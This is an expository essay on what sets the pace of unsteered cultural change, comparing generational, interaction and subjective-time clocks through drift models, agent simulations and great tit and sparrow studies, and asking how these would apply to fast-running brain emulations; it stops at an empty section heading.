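# What paces cultural drift, and whether the pace carries over to sped-up minds

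## What is meant by a clock of cultural drift

Cultural drift is change in a group's shared habits, norms or values that no one steers. It is easiest to see in a group that has lost touch with the society it came from. A crew that spends a year alone at a polar station comes home with its own jokes and its own rules about who washes up. A settlement that no ship has visited for a century may have its own accent and its own idea of a decent marriage. The settlement has had a hundred times as many years to change, but the two groups differ in other ways too. Everyone in the settlement who remembered the old country has died, while the crew lost nobody. The settlers have also had far more conversations and more time to change their minds. Any one of these differences, rather than the number of years, might set the pace of drift. Years would then be a reliable measure of drift only while they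 rise in step with whatever sets the pace.

According to the sociologist Karl Mannheim in *The Problem of Generations* (1927), the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey wanted historians of ideas to measure time in generations instead of months and decades, because he wanted a measure that works from inside the process.

### Drift and divergence

In its narrow sense, cultural drift is change that comes only from chance in who copies whom. The idea comes from genetics. In *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*, Billiard and Alvergne (2017) complain that early writers used the term vaguely and confused directional change with the gradual accumulation of undirected individual variation. The archaeologist Lewis Binford tried to define it more precisely. He thought chance could account for small differences between the artefacts of different groups, but doubted it was strong enough to shift norms.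 In 1981 two geneticists, Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, modelled the narrow sense mathematically, with new individuals taking their traits from cultural "parents" drawn at random.

A small calculation shows why the size of the group matters. Suppose one member in ten knows a certain song, and each newcomer learns the songs of one old member picked at random. If ten newcomers take over from a group of ten, the chance that none of them picks the singer is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, and the song is gone. With a thousand newcomers and a hundred singers the chance is 0.9 to the thousandth power, which is zero for any practical purpose. (Whether larger populations also end up with more complex cultures is a further claim, and Billiard and Alvergne report that some scholars reject it.)

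In the broad sense, cultural drift is any unsteered cultural change, whatever its cause. The economist Robin Hanson uses this sense in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He focuses on norms and status markers, which one person can hardly vary alone among friends, and leaves out songs and technology.

The choice between the narrow and broad senses of drift affects the answer about pace. If a woman thinks alone for thirty years and loses her faith, she has copied nobody, so her change is not drift in the narrow sense. It may be part of drift in the broad sense if enough of her neighbours do the same. And if Binford was right, narrow drift may not affect the very norms and values that people most want to know about. "Drift" without a qualifier therefore means the broad sense here.

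Divergence is the growing difference between a separated group and the population it came from, and it depends on how both change. A settlement that kept every custom of its founders would still diverge, because the home country would keep changing. Two groups can also change a great deal but hardly diverge if the same events change them in the same way.

### Three clocks and the calendar

A clock of cultural drift is a count of something that happens in a group, where the same count goes with roughly the same amount of cultural change, whatever else varies. There are three serious candidates for what to count.

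The generational clock counts how often members who die or leave are replaced by newcomers who do not yet know the culture. For example, an office keeps up a Friday lunch for fifteen years, then lets it lapse within months of the retirement of the two people who cared about it, though nobody argued against it. Mannheim makes the fullest case for this clock by imagining a society in which one generation lives for ever and none follows. Such a society would lack what he calls "fresh contact", in which a new person takes up an inherited culture from a different distance and with different uses in mind. It would also lack forgetting. Memories that people acquire first-hand bind them more strongly than memories they take over from others, so someone with a long past fits each new experience into an existing framework, which is lost when that person dies. Mannheim concludes that a basic attitude,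 once established in a society without death, would probably persist, and that a human race living for ever "would have to learn to forget".

Mannheim bases this argument on reasoning, not data, and he allows that fresh contact can also happen without a birth, as when someone emigrates or a peasant moves to town. He thinks this kind of contact is weaker, and that it could carry a deathless society through changed conditions only if its members had perfectly elastic minds. How elastic minds are is an empirical question.

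Auguste Comte, the French founder of positivism, held that halving the human lifespan would speed up progress and lengthening it would slow progress down, because the old act as a brake. Mannheim rejected this assumption about the old, noting that elderly liberals in the Germany of his day were often more progressive than the student associations. So replacement may make room for change without determining its direction. David Hume thought that if each generation vanished before the next appeared, as with butterflies, each new generation could choose its government from scratch. If he was right, counting replacements is not enough, because the overlap between old and young also matters.

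The interaction clock counts the occasions on which people influence one another. Two flatmates who talk every evening build up a private vocabulary in a few months, while two cousins who meet only at Christmas may never do so. Writers on cultural transmission distinguish vertical learning (from parents), oblique learning (from other members of the previous generation) and horizontal learning (from peers), terms that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces to Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman. Horizontal learning needs no births or deaths, so a closed group, one whose membership stays the same, could in principle keep drifting for as long as its members keep talking. But more talk may not always mean more change. People often conform to the majority, and in a group that does so, further conversations might only reinforce the habits its members already share.

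The third view, the subjective-time clock, is that cultural drift depends on how much time members experience, because each person's views shift with experience and reflection. A mother may be strict with her first child and easygoing with her fourth, though nobody persuaded her to change. If most parents in a village soften in the same way, the village's norm about children changes even though the people are the same. The weakness of this view is that private changes of mind add up to a cultural change only when many of them point the same way or when they spread. Otherwise they largely cancel out.

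Outside events, such as a new technology, a war or a jump in the price of bread, are a separate influence on a culture, and they keep to calendar time. Their effects can easily be mistaken for those of any of the clocks. If a village takes up the telephone while its old people are dying, someone may credit the young for a change in manners that the telephone caused.

### Why human history cannot separate them

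In an ordinary human society all of these counts rise together. A new generation takes over about every 25 years, people have a roughly steady number of contacts per day, and everyone lives through exactly one year per calendar year. Suppose, to make the difficulty precise, that cultural change is a simple sum: an amount a for each generation that passes, b for each interaction, c for each lived year and e for each calendar year of outside events. Over T calendar years there are T/25 generations, kT interactions (where k is the yearly number) and T lived years. The total is then

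change = a(T/25) + b(kT) + cT + eT = (a/25 + bk + c + e) × T.

A historian with perfect records of one society over one, two and three centuries could learn the value of the bracket but not of its separate parts. Drift caused entirely by turnover would produce the same curve as drift caused entirely by reflection. Real change is surely more complicated than a sum, but a more complicated formula would not separate the parts either, because every quantity in it would still be a function of T.

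Comparing societies with different generation lengths instead would be difficult. The figure of 25 years is a round one, and the writers Mannheim surveys mostly put a generation at 15 or 30 years, but much of that spread comes from differences in definition. The statistician Gustav Rümelin defined a generation as men's average age at marriage plus half the average period of marital fertility. He applied this definition to several countries and got a little over 34 years for France and a little over 36 for Germany. Two years is a very small difference to test with, and France and Germany differed in many other ways.

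Theories of cultural change also mix different clocks together. Dilthey defines a generation as people who went through the same influences in their formative years, so his inner measure is partly a count of replacements and partly a count of experience. He didn't need to choose between them, because in humans the two go together. Survey researchers face a closely related difficulty, the age-period-cohort problem.

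Time, experience and turnover don't always go together. The polar crew has a year of talk and experience with no replacements, while a firm with high turnover can replace half its staff in the same year. Such cases offer some evidence, but only over short periods. Nobody has observed a human group for three hundred years without replacing any members, because people don't live that long.

### Minds that would pull the clocks apart

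An emulated mind, or emulation, is a hypothetical computer model of one person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish it from a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs without reproducing their internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. Their minimum standard for an emulation also includes full plasticity, meaning that connections between neurons can grow and disappear. This matters for drift because a mind that could not learn could not change its habits.

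Three features make such minds interesting here. An emulation need not age or die, so a group of them could go on indefinitely without replacing anyone. An emulation's owner could copy it, and the copy would already know the group's culture, so the new member would not be a newcomer in the sense the generational clock requires. Emulations could also run fast. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, summarises Hanson's expectation that emulations would run at widely different speeds, some living whole lifetimes while others begin a single thought. Doubling the speed roughly doubles the computing power a mind needs and leaves its memory needs about the same, so the choice of speed would depend largely on cost.

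None of this exists. Zanichelli and colleagues describe work on mouse and human brains as still at the proof-of-concept stage. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses, the junctions between neurons, is about one cubic millimetre, and researchers had fully checked 104 of its some 16,000 neurons. Even simplified models of a mammal's brain strain present hardware when they run in real time, let alone a thousand times faster. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced an emulation of a fruit fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons, in a virtual body (The Decoder, *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*). Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, responded by calling for careful definitions and agreed tests before anyone makes such claims. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by one of the 2025 report's authors, calls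 it plausible that a human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades, though not the next few years.

The speed-up of an emulation is the number of years it lives through in one calendar year. A lived year here means the amount of perceiving, learning and thinking that a human brain does in a year. It cannot be defined by how long the year feels. Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, distinguishes how long an experience felt from how long people judge it to have lasted, and points out that time would presumably seem neither fast nor slow to a mind running at its usual speed.

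The counts below are for a closed group of emulations after one calendar year at a speed-up of 1,000, a figure used only for illustration.

| Quantity | Amount in one calendar year | Clock that counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Lived time | 1,000 years | Subjective-time clock |
| The same span in human generations of 25 years | 40 | None, since no generation passes |
| Members replaced | 0 | Generational clock |
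| Interactions, if the minds talk at their own speed | About 1,000 times a human group's yearly total | Interaction clock |
| Outside events | 1 year's worth | None; these keep calendar time |

The "thousand years" in the second row is easy to misread. The distance between medieval and modern Europe built up over some forty generations, as people died and were born. Applying that distance to the emulations assumes that the deaths and births did not matter.

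The generational clock shows no time passing for the group, while the subjective-time clock shows a thousand years. The interaction clock also shows a thousand years, but only because of the condition in the table, and it would change if the group's habits did. If the members talked half as much per lived year as humans do, it would show about 500 years' worth of human contact. Talk with outsiders would lower it much further, because the slowest participant sets the pace of any exchange, as Sandberg (2018) observes in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*. A ten-minute chat with an ordinary human would take an emulation at this speed about a week of lived time. An emulation that spoke only to humans, one at a time, would have no more conversation in the year than a human does. Sandberg therefore expects fast systems to talk mostly to other fast systems, which would raise the count back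 towards a thousand and isolate the group further.

One year has passed for the society outside, by every measure. Almost all of the divergence would therefore have to come from the emulations, whereas in the human settlement both sides had a century to change.

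## Mathematical models and what their time step stands for

A mathematical model can separate counts that rise together in human history, because the modeller decides who copies whom and how often. That decision also sets what paces cultural change in the model before anyone runs it. If members learn only once, when they arrive, the culture can change only as members are replaced, whatever parameter values are used. It therefore matters what one time step stands for in each model, and whether the modeller had any reason besides convenience for choosing it.

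### Newcomers who copy once

The standard model of narrow drift comes from genetics. Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright introduced it independently in the 1930s, as *Stochastic Models of Evolution in Genetics, Ecology and Linguistics* recounts. In the cultural version of this Wright-Fisher model, the process by which the song disappeared in the earlier example repeats at each step in a group of N members. Each member holds one variant of some habit, such as a way of decorating pots, and nobody thinks any variant is better than another.

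Let H be the chance that two different members hold different variants. Two newcomers copy the same old member with probability 1/N, and then they are bound to match. Otherwise they have copied two different old members, who differed with probability H. So after one generation

new H = (1 − 1/N) × old H.

Variation falls by a fraction 1/N per generation, so it halves in about 0.69N generations (N × ln 2). For a group of 100, that is 69 generations, or about 1,700 years at 25 years per generation. Geneticists often write 2N instead of N because many organisms carry two copies of each gene. *Population genetics* (2024), an introduction for physicists, uses this convention.

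Archaeologists adopted the model early. Neiman (1995), in *Stylistic Variation in Evolutionary Perspective*, applied it to decorated pottery from Woodland sites in Illinois. The model treats changes in style as the combined result of new variants that are no better or worse than the old ones and chance in which variants people copy from one another. Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004), in *Random drift and culture change*, simulated it with a small probability μ that a newcomer invents a variant instead of copying one. A few variants became very popular and most stayed rare, with popularity roughly following a power law. The paper reports a similar pattern in American first names, pottery motifs from Neolithic Germany and the patents cited in new patent applications.

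The model's good fit does not support the generational clock, even though the model replaces everybody at each step. Its "individuals" are newborn babies for names, pots or households for motifs, and single citations for patents, and an inventor can cite a patent without anybody dying. The shape of the pattern depends on the product of N and μ, and a longer run mainly lengthens its tail, so the real length of a step hardly affects the data. Bentley and colleagues say they cannot fix this product for names, because the innovation rate depends on "our arbitrary definition of a 'time step'". They can still compare two groups over the same step, because its length then cancels out. The census sample had 4,275 female names and 1,219 male ones. From that ratio they predicted a difference of 0.13 between the slopes of the two power laws, and the baby-name records showed 0.14.

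*Inferring processes of cultural transmission* (2017) points out that the model's assumptions probably fail for culture, and that researchers have yet to show that its predictions differ from those of models in which people copy in other ways. So a good fit may not show that people copied at random, let alone when they copied.

### Living members who copy again

A model can instead let the members stay and go on copying. *Turnover Rate of Popularity Charts in Neutral Models* (2011) uses one in which, at each step, a randomly chosen person takes up a new artefact, either by copying someone else or by inventing one. The paper reasonably justifies this by saying that people change their tastes one by one. The mathematics is the same as in a model by the statistician Patrick Moran, and only the meaning of a step differs. In Moran's model, each step stands for one individual dying and another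 reproducing, while here nobody dies.

When people copy one at a time, a random pair of members includes the latest copier with probability 2/N, and the other member is the person copied with probability about 1/N. Each act of copying therefore removes about 2/N² of the variation, and N acts, enough for everyone to have copied once on average, remove about 2/N. That is twice the loss in a generation of the first model, and *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models* (2024) gives the same factor of two. The loss is greater because chance determines both whose variant disappears and whose variant replaces it. When the whole group copies at once, everyone's old variant is replaced, so chance determines only whose variants are copied. *Nonmonotonic Effects of Migration in Subdivided Populations* (2013) matches the two models by counting each event as 2/N of a generation. In a group of 100, 50 acts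 of copying therefore cause as much drift as replacing all 100 people at once.

If each of the 100 members recopies about once a week, the half-life of variation is 35 weeks, compared with 1,700 years for newcomers who copy once, which is about 2,600 times as long. A factor of two comes from the extra luck in recopying, and the remaining factor of 1,300 is the number of weeks in 25 years.

Linguists and physicists often use a closely related model, the voter model, in which members sit on a network and each occasionally adopts the variant of a randomly chosen neighbour. According to *Statistical field theory for dialectology* (2025), the continuous form of the Wright-Fisher model approximates the voter model well when the group is well connected. For most purposes the two are interchangeable, since their curves have the same shape and differ only in the units on the time axis. That difference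 matters here, though, because the question is what each time step stands for.

In *Rates of cultural change and patterns of cultural accumulation in stochastic models*, Aoki, Lehmann and Feldman (2011) challenge the common claim that culture changes faster when people learn from their peers than when they learn from their parents. They argue that the claim follows from assuming separate generations, within which people can copy their peers many times but their parents only once, so the faster change comes from the extra copying. In their own Moran-type model, each person copies once, at birth, and the rate of change is the same whether they copy a parent, an elder or a peer.

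The interaction clock is the right one for a closed group only if interactions are counted as they are in these models, as occasions when a person gives up one variant and adopts someone else's. Once a week may be about right for slang, but it is absurd for religion. If members reconsider a habit once in ten years instead, the half-life for a group of 100 rises from 35 weeks to about 350 years, even though they may chat just as often. Extra conversation speeds up drift only to the extent that it makes people switch more often, and models of this kind can't be used to work out that extent.

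The same mathematics can also describe change within a single person. The model in *Utterance Selection Model of Language Change*, which its developers later applied to the origins of New Zealand English, represents a speaker's grammar as the frequencies with which he or she uses competing variants. The random part of their change over time matches that of gene frequencies in a large Wright-Fisher population. The population is in effect a stock of utterances in one speaker's memory, where newer utterances displace older ones. A closed group can therefore drift even if no member switches completely from one variant to another, though the weight of each new utterance is still an assumption of the model.

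### Where new variants come from

Random copying removes variation without creating any. If the group of 100 starts evenly split between two greetings and recopies weekly, it will be unanimous after about 69 weeks on average. After that, the interaction clock keeps advancing as members copy each other, but they all keep the same greeting. Turnover doesn't change this, because newcomers have only one greeting to copy. The group will stay unanimous unless new variants keep arising.

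In the long run, then, the supply of new variants matters most, and there is a short formula for it. Aoki and colleagues define the long-term rate of cultural change as

R = N × u × π,

where u is the rate at which each member produces new variants and π is the chance that a new variant eventually takes over the whole group. With random copying, π is easy to find. If one waits long enough, everybody's variant will trace back to a single person alive today, and each of the N people has the same chance of being that person. A new variant starts with one holder, so its chance is 1/N, and

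R = N × u × 1/N = u.

The rate of change does not depend on the size of the group. If each person invents a new greeting once a century, a village of 100 produces one new greeting a year, and each new greeting has a 1 per cent chance of taking over. A town of 10,000 produces a hundred a year, each with a 0.01 per cent chance. Both places therefore change their greeting about once a century. If the society they came from changes at the same rate, new differences between it and either place build up twice as fast.

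Group size does affect how long a takeover lasts. Aoki and colleagues calculate that a successful variant needs on average 24 rounds of N copying events to spread through a group of 25, and 124 rounds in a group of 125. Size also affects how fast a group changes soon after it splits off. At that stage the group is mostly losing some of the variants it brought from home and settling on others, which happens faster in a small group and at a pace set by copying. The rate u sets the pace only once few of those variants are left. A clock based on copying may therefore fit a separated group's first years but not its later history.

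Aoki and colleagues state u per individual per generation, and when they model a steady supply of innovations, only newborns innovate. On that reading, a group without births would never produce anything new. But if most new variants begin as copying mistakes, u follows the interaction clock. If people mostly think them up while living their lives, u follows the subjective-time clock, and if new tools and new trouble prompt them, it follows calendar time. The formula holds in all of these cases, so finding out what paces long-run drift requires knowing what produces new variants, which the formula does not specify.

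It also holds only while nobody cares which variant they copy. Aoki and colleagues worked out the rate for some other habits of copying, setting u at one innovation per person per generation:

| How newcomers copy | Rate of change, 25 people | Rate of change, 125 people |
|---|---|---|
| One member at random | 1 | 1 |
| The majority among four members, with rare exceptions | 0.0000034 | about 10⁻²⁴ |
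| The new variant, if any of four members has it | 19.6 | 94.6 |
| A single teacher, who innovates twice as often as others | 1.52 | 1.504 |

The conformist group of 25 would take about 296,000 generations to complete one change. Aoki and colleagues warn that their rules are extreme and that the figures are useful only for comparison. Still, the figures differ so widely that how people copy could easily matter more than how often they copy or how often newcomers arrive. When newcomers prefer novelty, group size matters again, which is relevant to minds that someone can copy at will.

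The result in the teacher's row depends on death, though the row doesn't show it. Everyone copies the teacher, so another member's invention can spread only if the teacher dies and someone who holds the invention becomes the next teacher. If the teacher never died, nobody else's ideas would ever take over, however many newcomers arrived.

### Stubborn members and naive newcomers

Random-copying models leave out the fact that some habits work better than others and that people get set in their ways. Dyble and Micheletti (2024), in *Population turnover, behavioral conservatism, and rates of cultural evolution*, built a model that includes both. It followed an experiment in which groups of great tits switched to a better foraging technique sooner when naive birds kept replacing experienced ones.

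Their group faces a problem with two solutions. A share n of the members is naive and knows neither, a share i uses the inefficient solution and a share e uses the efficient one, so that n + i + e = 1. Everybody starts out inefficient. The rates in the model are these:

- m, turnover: the rate at which naive newcomers replace members of every kind
- μ, innovation: the rate at which inefficient members discover the efficient solution by themselves
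- s_i and s_e, learning: the rates at which a learner picks up the inefficient or the efficient solution from a user, with s_e larger than s_i
- c, conservatism: a number from 0 to 1. Naive members always try to learn from the people they meet, while members who already have a solution try only with probability 1 − c.

If a dash marks the rate of change of a share, the equations (with like terms collected) are

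n′ = m(i + e) − s_e·n·e − s_i·n·i

i′ = −μi − mi + s_i·n·i − (1 − c)(s_e − s_i)·i·e

e′ = μi − me + s_e·n·e + (1 − c)(s_e − s_i)·i·e

The last line gives the change in the efficient share. The share gains members who find the solution alone (μi) and naive members who learn from efficient ones (s_e·n·e), and it loses those whom newcomers replace (me). The final term counts the established members who switch to the better solution minus those who switch to the worse one.

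Dyble and Micheletti's main example has μ = 0.01, s_i = 0.1, s_e = 0.5 and c = 0.75. Solving the equations for a closed group (m = 0) gives about 23 steps until half the members are efficient. When newcomers with no knowledge replace a tenth of the group per step (m = 0.1), it takes only about 19 steps.

Newcomers help because they learn faster than established members. A naive member who meets an efficient one learns at rate 0.5, while an established inefficient member converts at a net rate of only 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. Replacing inefficient members with naive ones therefore speeds up the group's learning, and here that gain outweighs the loss of some members who were already efficient. If c is zero, established members are as willing to learn as anyone, and their net rate rises to 0.4, close to a newcomer's 0.5. The closed group then gets halfway in about 9 steps, and turnover slows it down.

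Turnover also puts a ceiling on the result. In the long run the inefficient solution disappears, and the naive share is steady when the newcomers who arrive (m·e) balance the naive members who learn (s_e·n·e). That gives n = m/s_e, so the efficient share settles at

1 − m/s_e.

In the example this is 80 per cent, compared with 100 per cent in a closed group. The efficient solution can hold a majority only if m is less than half of s_e. If m exceeds s_e, the solution dies out because newcomers arrive faster than the group can teach them.

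How much of this applies to people again depends on the time step. Dyble and Micheletti define it as a period in which one act of social learning can occur, more likely days or weeks than generations, so turnover per step must be far below 0.1. They argue that real populations therefore fall in the range where turnover speeds up change. That may be so, but at such a low rate the effect is small. With weekly steps and a 25-year generation, m is about 1/1,300, and turnover shortens the 23 steps by well under one, because people change their habit within six months, before many of them could die.

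The results differ greatly for habits that people never give up by persuasion, which the model represents by setting c to 1. If the learning rates stay the same and each member has only a 1 in 100,000 chance per week of discovering the better way, conversation has no effect in a closed group, and half the members take over 1,300 years to switch. With ordinary human turnover, this takes about 50 years, because newcomers who happen to meet an efficient member pick up the better way and keep it. (The equations treat shares as smooth quantities, so these figures assume a large population.) The same model can therefore behave like an interaction clock or a generational clock, depending largely on the value of c.

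If every rate in the equations is multiplied by 1,000, turnover included, the shares pass through the same values 1,000 times sooner. The end point stays the same because it depends only on the ratio of m to s_e. This simple rescaling doesn't apply to a closed group of fast minds who never die, because their learning and innovation run 1,000 times faster while m is zero. For the stubborn habit just described, rescaling would turn 50 years into about 19 days. The closed group would still need 1,300 lived years, which take 16 calendar months at that speed. That is very quick by the standards of the society outside, but about 25 times slower than rescaling would suggest.

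The model is of limited use for norms because it describes only how a better solution competes with a worse one, and nothing changes once the better one has taken over. It can help predict how quickly a group drops an old habit, but it is little help in predicting how far a group's norms will drift when nobody agrees on what the efficient solution would be, as with ideas of a decent marriage.

Chimento and Aplin (2024), in *Understanding the role of naive learners in cultural change*, simulated a similar contest with agents who also learn from the rewards they get from each behaviour. They varied how many agents newcomers replaced at a time and how often. Some combinations favoured the more rewarding behaviour more than others did, partly because turnover changed which behaviours the agents knew and partly because agents who knew both came to value the better one more. The effects depended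 on the social network and on how the agents learned. If real groups are like this, the number of replacements alone is too crude a measure of the pace of cultural change, since the same number of newcomers could have different effects if they arrived all at once or a few at a time.

### Closed and renewed groups in simulation

Researchers also study whether agents who start with no shared language arrive at one. This work is relevant to drift because some of these groups stop making progress, and researchers can then check whether newcomers restart it.

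Spike, Stadler and colleagues (2016), in *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling*, rebuilt four earlier models in a common form, with ten agents, five meanings and five signals. An agent's memory works like a set of urns, one for each meaning, with a ball for every remembered use of a signal. To express a meaning, the agent draws a ball from that meaning's urn. In the simplest version, each successful exchange adds a ball to the memories of both speaker and hearer. The researchers ran this with a closed group, whose members kept learning, and with gradual replacement, where each new agent learned from 35 interactions, then replaced the oldest agent and stopped learning.

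None of the 10,000 closed runs reached a system in which every meaning had its own unambiguous signal, while groups with gradual replacement reliably did. But closed groups also reached one reliably when each agent could hold at most 35 memories, or when only the hearer updated its memory after an exchange and deleted the association that had just failed. They succeeded too in another of the models, in which agents deleted competing meanings of a signal as they learned. The replacement result is therefore weaker evidence for the generational clock than it would be alone. Spike and colleagues conclude that some loss of information is necessary and that death is just one way to cause it.

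The reason is that one more ball can noticeably shift the proportions in an urn of ten, but shifts them by at most about a tenth of a percentage point in an urn of a thousand. The group's confused first attempts never leave the urns, and each later experience counts for less. Mannheim's remark that a deathless race would have to learn to forget is almost literally true of these agents. They are also a problem for a simple subjective-time clock, because if old memories never fade, each further year of life changes a mind less than the last. A thousand lived years would then bring far less than ten times the change of the first hundred. It is doubtful how far this carries over to people, since people do forget.

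Lipowska and Lipowski (2018), in *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, used much larger populations and varied the network. Their agents also add weight to a word each time they use it successfully, and in most runs the choice of word depends on the square of its weight, so an early favourite soon dominates. On a grid, where agents talk only to their neighbours, the population split into patches, each with its own word, and then froze. In one run with two objects to name, the map of words after 10 million rounds was almost the same as after 100,000.

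A very small amount of renewal was enough to undo the freeze. In simulations with a single object, Lipowska and Lipowski gave each agent a 1 in 10,000 chance of being replaced by a blank newcomer whenever its turn came to speak. If an agent had one turn a day, it would stay for about 27 years on average. With this renewal, the patches grew steadily as neighbouring areas came to agree. They seemed to grow by the same power of time at every renewal rate the researchers tried, which is odd if generational turnover sets the pace.

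The grid mattered as much as the lack of newcomers. A closed population quickly agreed on one name for one object when every agent could talk to every other, or when agents had about ten contacts each on a random network. With only two or three contacts each, it got stuck again. A small crew is more like the population where everyone can talk to everyone, and a country of villages is more like the grid. Even a well-connected closed population ended up with ambiguous words when it had ten objects to name and only 30 words to choose from. A renewal rate of 1 in 10,000 removed most of the ambiguity.

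In these simulations, renewal moves a group towards agreement but has little effect once the group agrees. The agents choose from a fixed list of words, so a newcomer to a population that already shares a word will almost always learn that word and pass it on.

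## Experiments and field studies that vary turnover

To separate the effect of turnover on cultural drift from the effects of time and interaction, researchers need to vary how many newcomers replace existing members of a living group while keeping days and interactions about the same. They can do this with small birds, which copy one another's habits and forage in flocks of half a dozen, but not with a human society.

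### Great tits and a sliding door

The experiment that prompted Dyble and Micheletti's model is also the cleanest test so far. Chimento, Alarcón-Nieto and Aplin (2021), in *Population turnover facilitates cultural selection for efficiency in birds*, kept wild-caught great tits in 18 groups of six. Each group had a box of mealworms behind a sliding door that a bird could push in either direction. The feeding hole was off centre, so the door had to move 2 cm one way but only 1 cm the other. One bird in each group already knew the longer push, after a week or two of training. The researchers blocked the shorter push for the first 12 days, and in 17 of the 18 groups other birds learned the longer one.

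The researchers then unblocked the door and watched for another 28 days. Nine groups kept the same members. In the other nine, the researchers replaced two birds a week with wild ones that had never seen the box, so each of these groups received eight newcomers.

| Over all 40 days | Nine fixed groups | Nine groups with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Door openings | 90,421 | 84,518 |
| Share that used the shorter push | 1.8% | 47% |
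| Birds that discovered the shorter push for themselves | 13 | 8 |
| Groups where it became the majority habit | 1 | 7 |

Both sets of groups went through the same 40 days and opened the door about equally often. If days or door openings had set the pace, the two columns would look similar. A split as uneven as seven groups against one would occur by chance only about 1.5 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test).

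The birds that discovered the shorter push were mostly experienced residents, and the fixed groups had more of them, so newcomers did not help mainly by bringing new ideas. Only 5 of the 21 discoverers switched to the shorter push for good. In one fixed group, two birds found it independently and used it now and then, but the group never took it up. Newcomers used the shorter push more than residents did, even when few birds around them were using it, so a discovery that a fixed group would not have taken up could spread when newcomers joined.

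Residents seem to have kept using the longer push out of habit. Of 53 birds that tried both pushes, 36 still mainly used the longer one afterward. Each extra day a bird had spent on the longer push before trying the other multiplied its odds of failing to switch by about 1.4. The number of other birds using the longer push made no clear difference, so pressure to conform was probably not what kept them from switching. This result fits poorly with the subjective-time clock, because more lived time made an individual less likely to change.

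The experiment is about how a better habit replaces a worse one, which is not drift in the narrow sense. Chimento and colleagues attribute the change to selection, since newcomers favoured the shorter push out of proportion to how often they could see it. If the hole had been in the middle of the door, newcomers would have had no reason to prefer the rarer push. Most would presumably have learned the common one, as 87 per cent of birds did on their first success after the 12 days, and turnover might then have changed nothing.

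Replacement both removed birds that had a fixed habit and added birds that had none. The experiment can't separate the effect of removal from the effect of addition, which would matter for a group that could grow without losing anyone.

Turnover had a cost as well. One of the nine groups lost the skill altogether, and no bird there rediscovered it.

Other animals show the same stubbornness, though not always. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* (Caldwell, Atkinson and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which five chimpanzees learned to dip a tool into a food box and then watched a person use a more rewarding technique. Only one adopted it. Later experiments with chimpanzees had mixed results. Caldwell and colleagues point out that a population's habits can improve even if no individual ever switches, as long as learners copy the better performers.

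An older experiment on a reef fish, the blue-headed wrasse, suggests that repeated replacement may not keep producing change at a steady rate. These fish mate at traditional sites, which newcomers learn from residents. When researchers replaced a whole population, the new fish chose different sites, but when they replaced the population again, the next fish chose the same sites as the first replacements. If change depended only on the number of replacements, the second would have changed the sites as much as the first. According to Chimento and colleagues, the result suggests that newcomers sampled the reef and chose sites on merit. If so, tradition had been preventing a change that the first replacement allowed, and there was no further change for the second to allow.

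### Song in a wild population

Bird songs are closer to arbitrary customs than ways of opening a door are. Caldwell and colleagues note that it is unclear whether new songs are any better than the ones they replace.

In *The demographic drivers of cultural evolution in bird song*, Merino Recalde, Estandía and colleagues (2025) studied the great tits of Wytham Woods near Oxford, which biologists have followed since 1947. Over three breeding seasons they left recorders beside nest boxes at dawn and collected 109,963 songs from 242 identified males. Each male sings between one and about ten song types. The researchers sorted the recordings into about 330 types and compared the songs in each neighbourhood from one year to the next.

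About 45% of the song types turned over each year, mainly because the birds themselves turned over. When males die or leave, many of their songs disappear from the population. The exact figure depends on how finely one divides similar songs into types, but comparisons between places should hold either way.

Over two years the change was smaller than the yearly figure implies. If every song type were equally likely to be replaced each year, 1 − 0.55² = 0.70 of them would be replaced over two years, but the measured figure was 0.59. Common songs last longer than rare ones, and some common types recorded over forty years ago are still in the population. A great tit lives 1.9 years on average, so these songs have survived for about twenty average lifetimes. Even in a species where replacement drives change, counting replacements would overestimate how much the population's songs had changed in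 the long run.

Song also changed more slowly in neighbourhoods where the birds were older, where more of them were immigrants and where they had moved further from their birthplaces. With the number of replacements held at its average, the statistical model predicts a yearly song turnover of 0.39 in a neighbourhood with the highest observed values of all three, and 0.72 in one with the lowest. Older birds slow change because they keep singing songs that are becoming rare. The effect of immigrants is more surprising, but young great tits move before they finish learning, so immigrants mostly learn their new neighbours' songs.

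*Cumulative cultural evolution, population structure and the origin of combinatoriality* reports a broadly similar result from simulations of language. Signals came to share reusable parts sooner when learners copied other learners than when they copied only more experienced individuals. If this holds for real groups, the pace depends on the age of the people newcomers copy as well as on the number of newcomers.

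The Wytham findings are observational, so some unmeasured feature of the older neighbourhoods could explain part of the difference. The link between song change and replacement also comes partly from how the species learns. A male settles on his songs at 10 or 11 months, before he first breeds, and keeps them more or less unchanged. If adults never changed their songs, only new adults could change the population's song, as in the models where members copy once. Researchers disagree somewhat about how fixed adult song is. *Cultural Transmission, Evolution, and Revolution in Vocal Displays* (Garland and McGregor, 2020) cites older work in which marked great tits kept learning songs throughout life. Even in that work, arrivals and departures explained most of the change in which songs were common.

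Replacement of individuals can be necessary for cultural change without setting its pace. *Mechanisms of Cultural Evolution in the Songs of Wild Bird Populations* (Williams, 2021) describes the clearest example, the Savannah sparrows on Kent Island in Canada. Each male learns one four-part song in his first year and sings it for life. Between 1982 and 2010, a train of clicks replaced a cluster of high notes in the opening part, possibly because it helped males attract mates. Another part, the buzz, stayed much the same over that period, as variants occasionally appeared but eventually disappeared.

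When a male died, the population lost his opening notes and his buzz together. Both parts of the song were therefore replaced the same number of times, yet only one changed. The difference must lie in how young birds learn each part or in which versions benefit the singer. In white-crowned sparrows, whose song also has one part that changed over the decades and one that stayed the same, first-year birds improvised 2.3 times as much in the part that changed. This suggests that learning may play a role.

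### Populations that relearn their song

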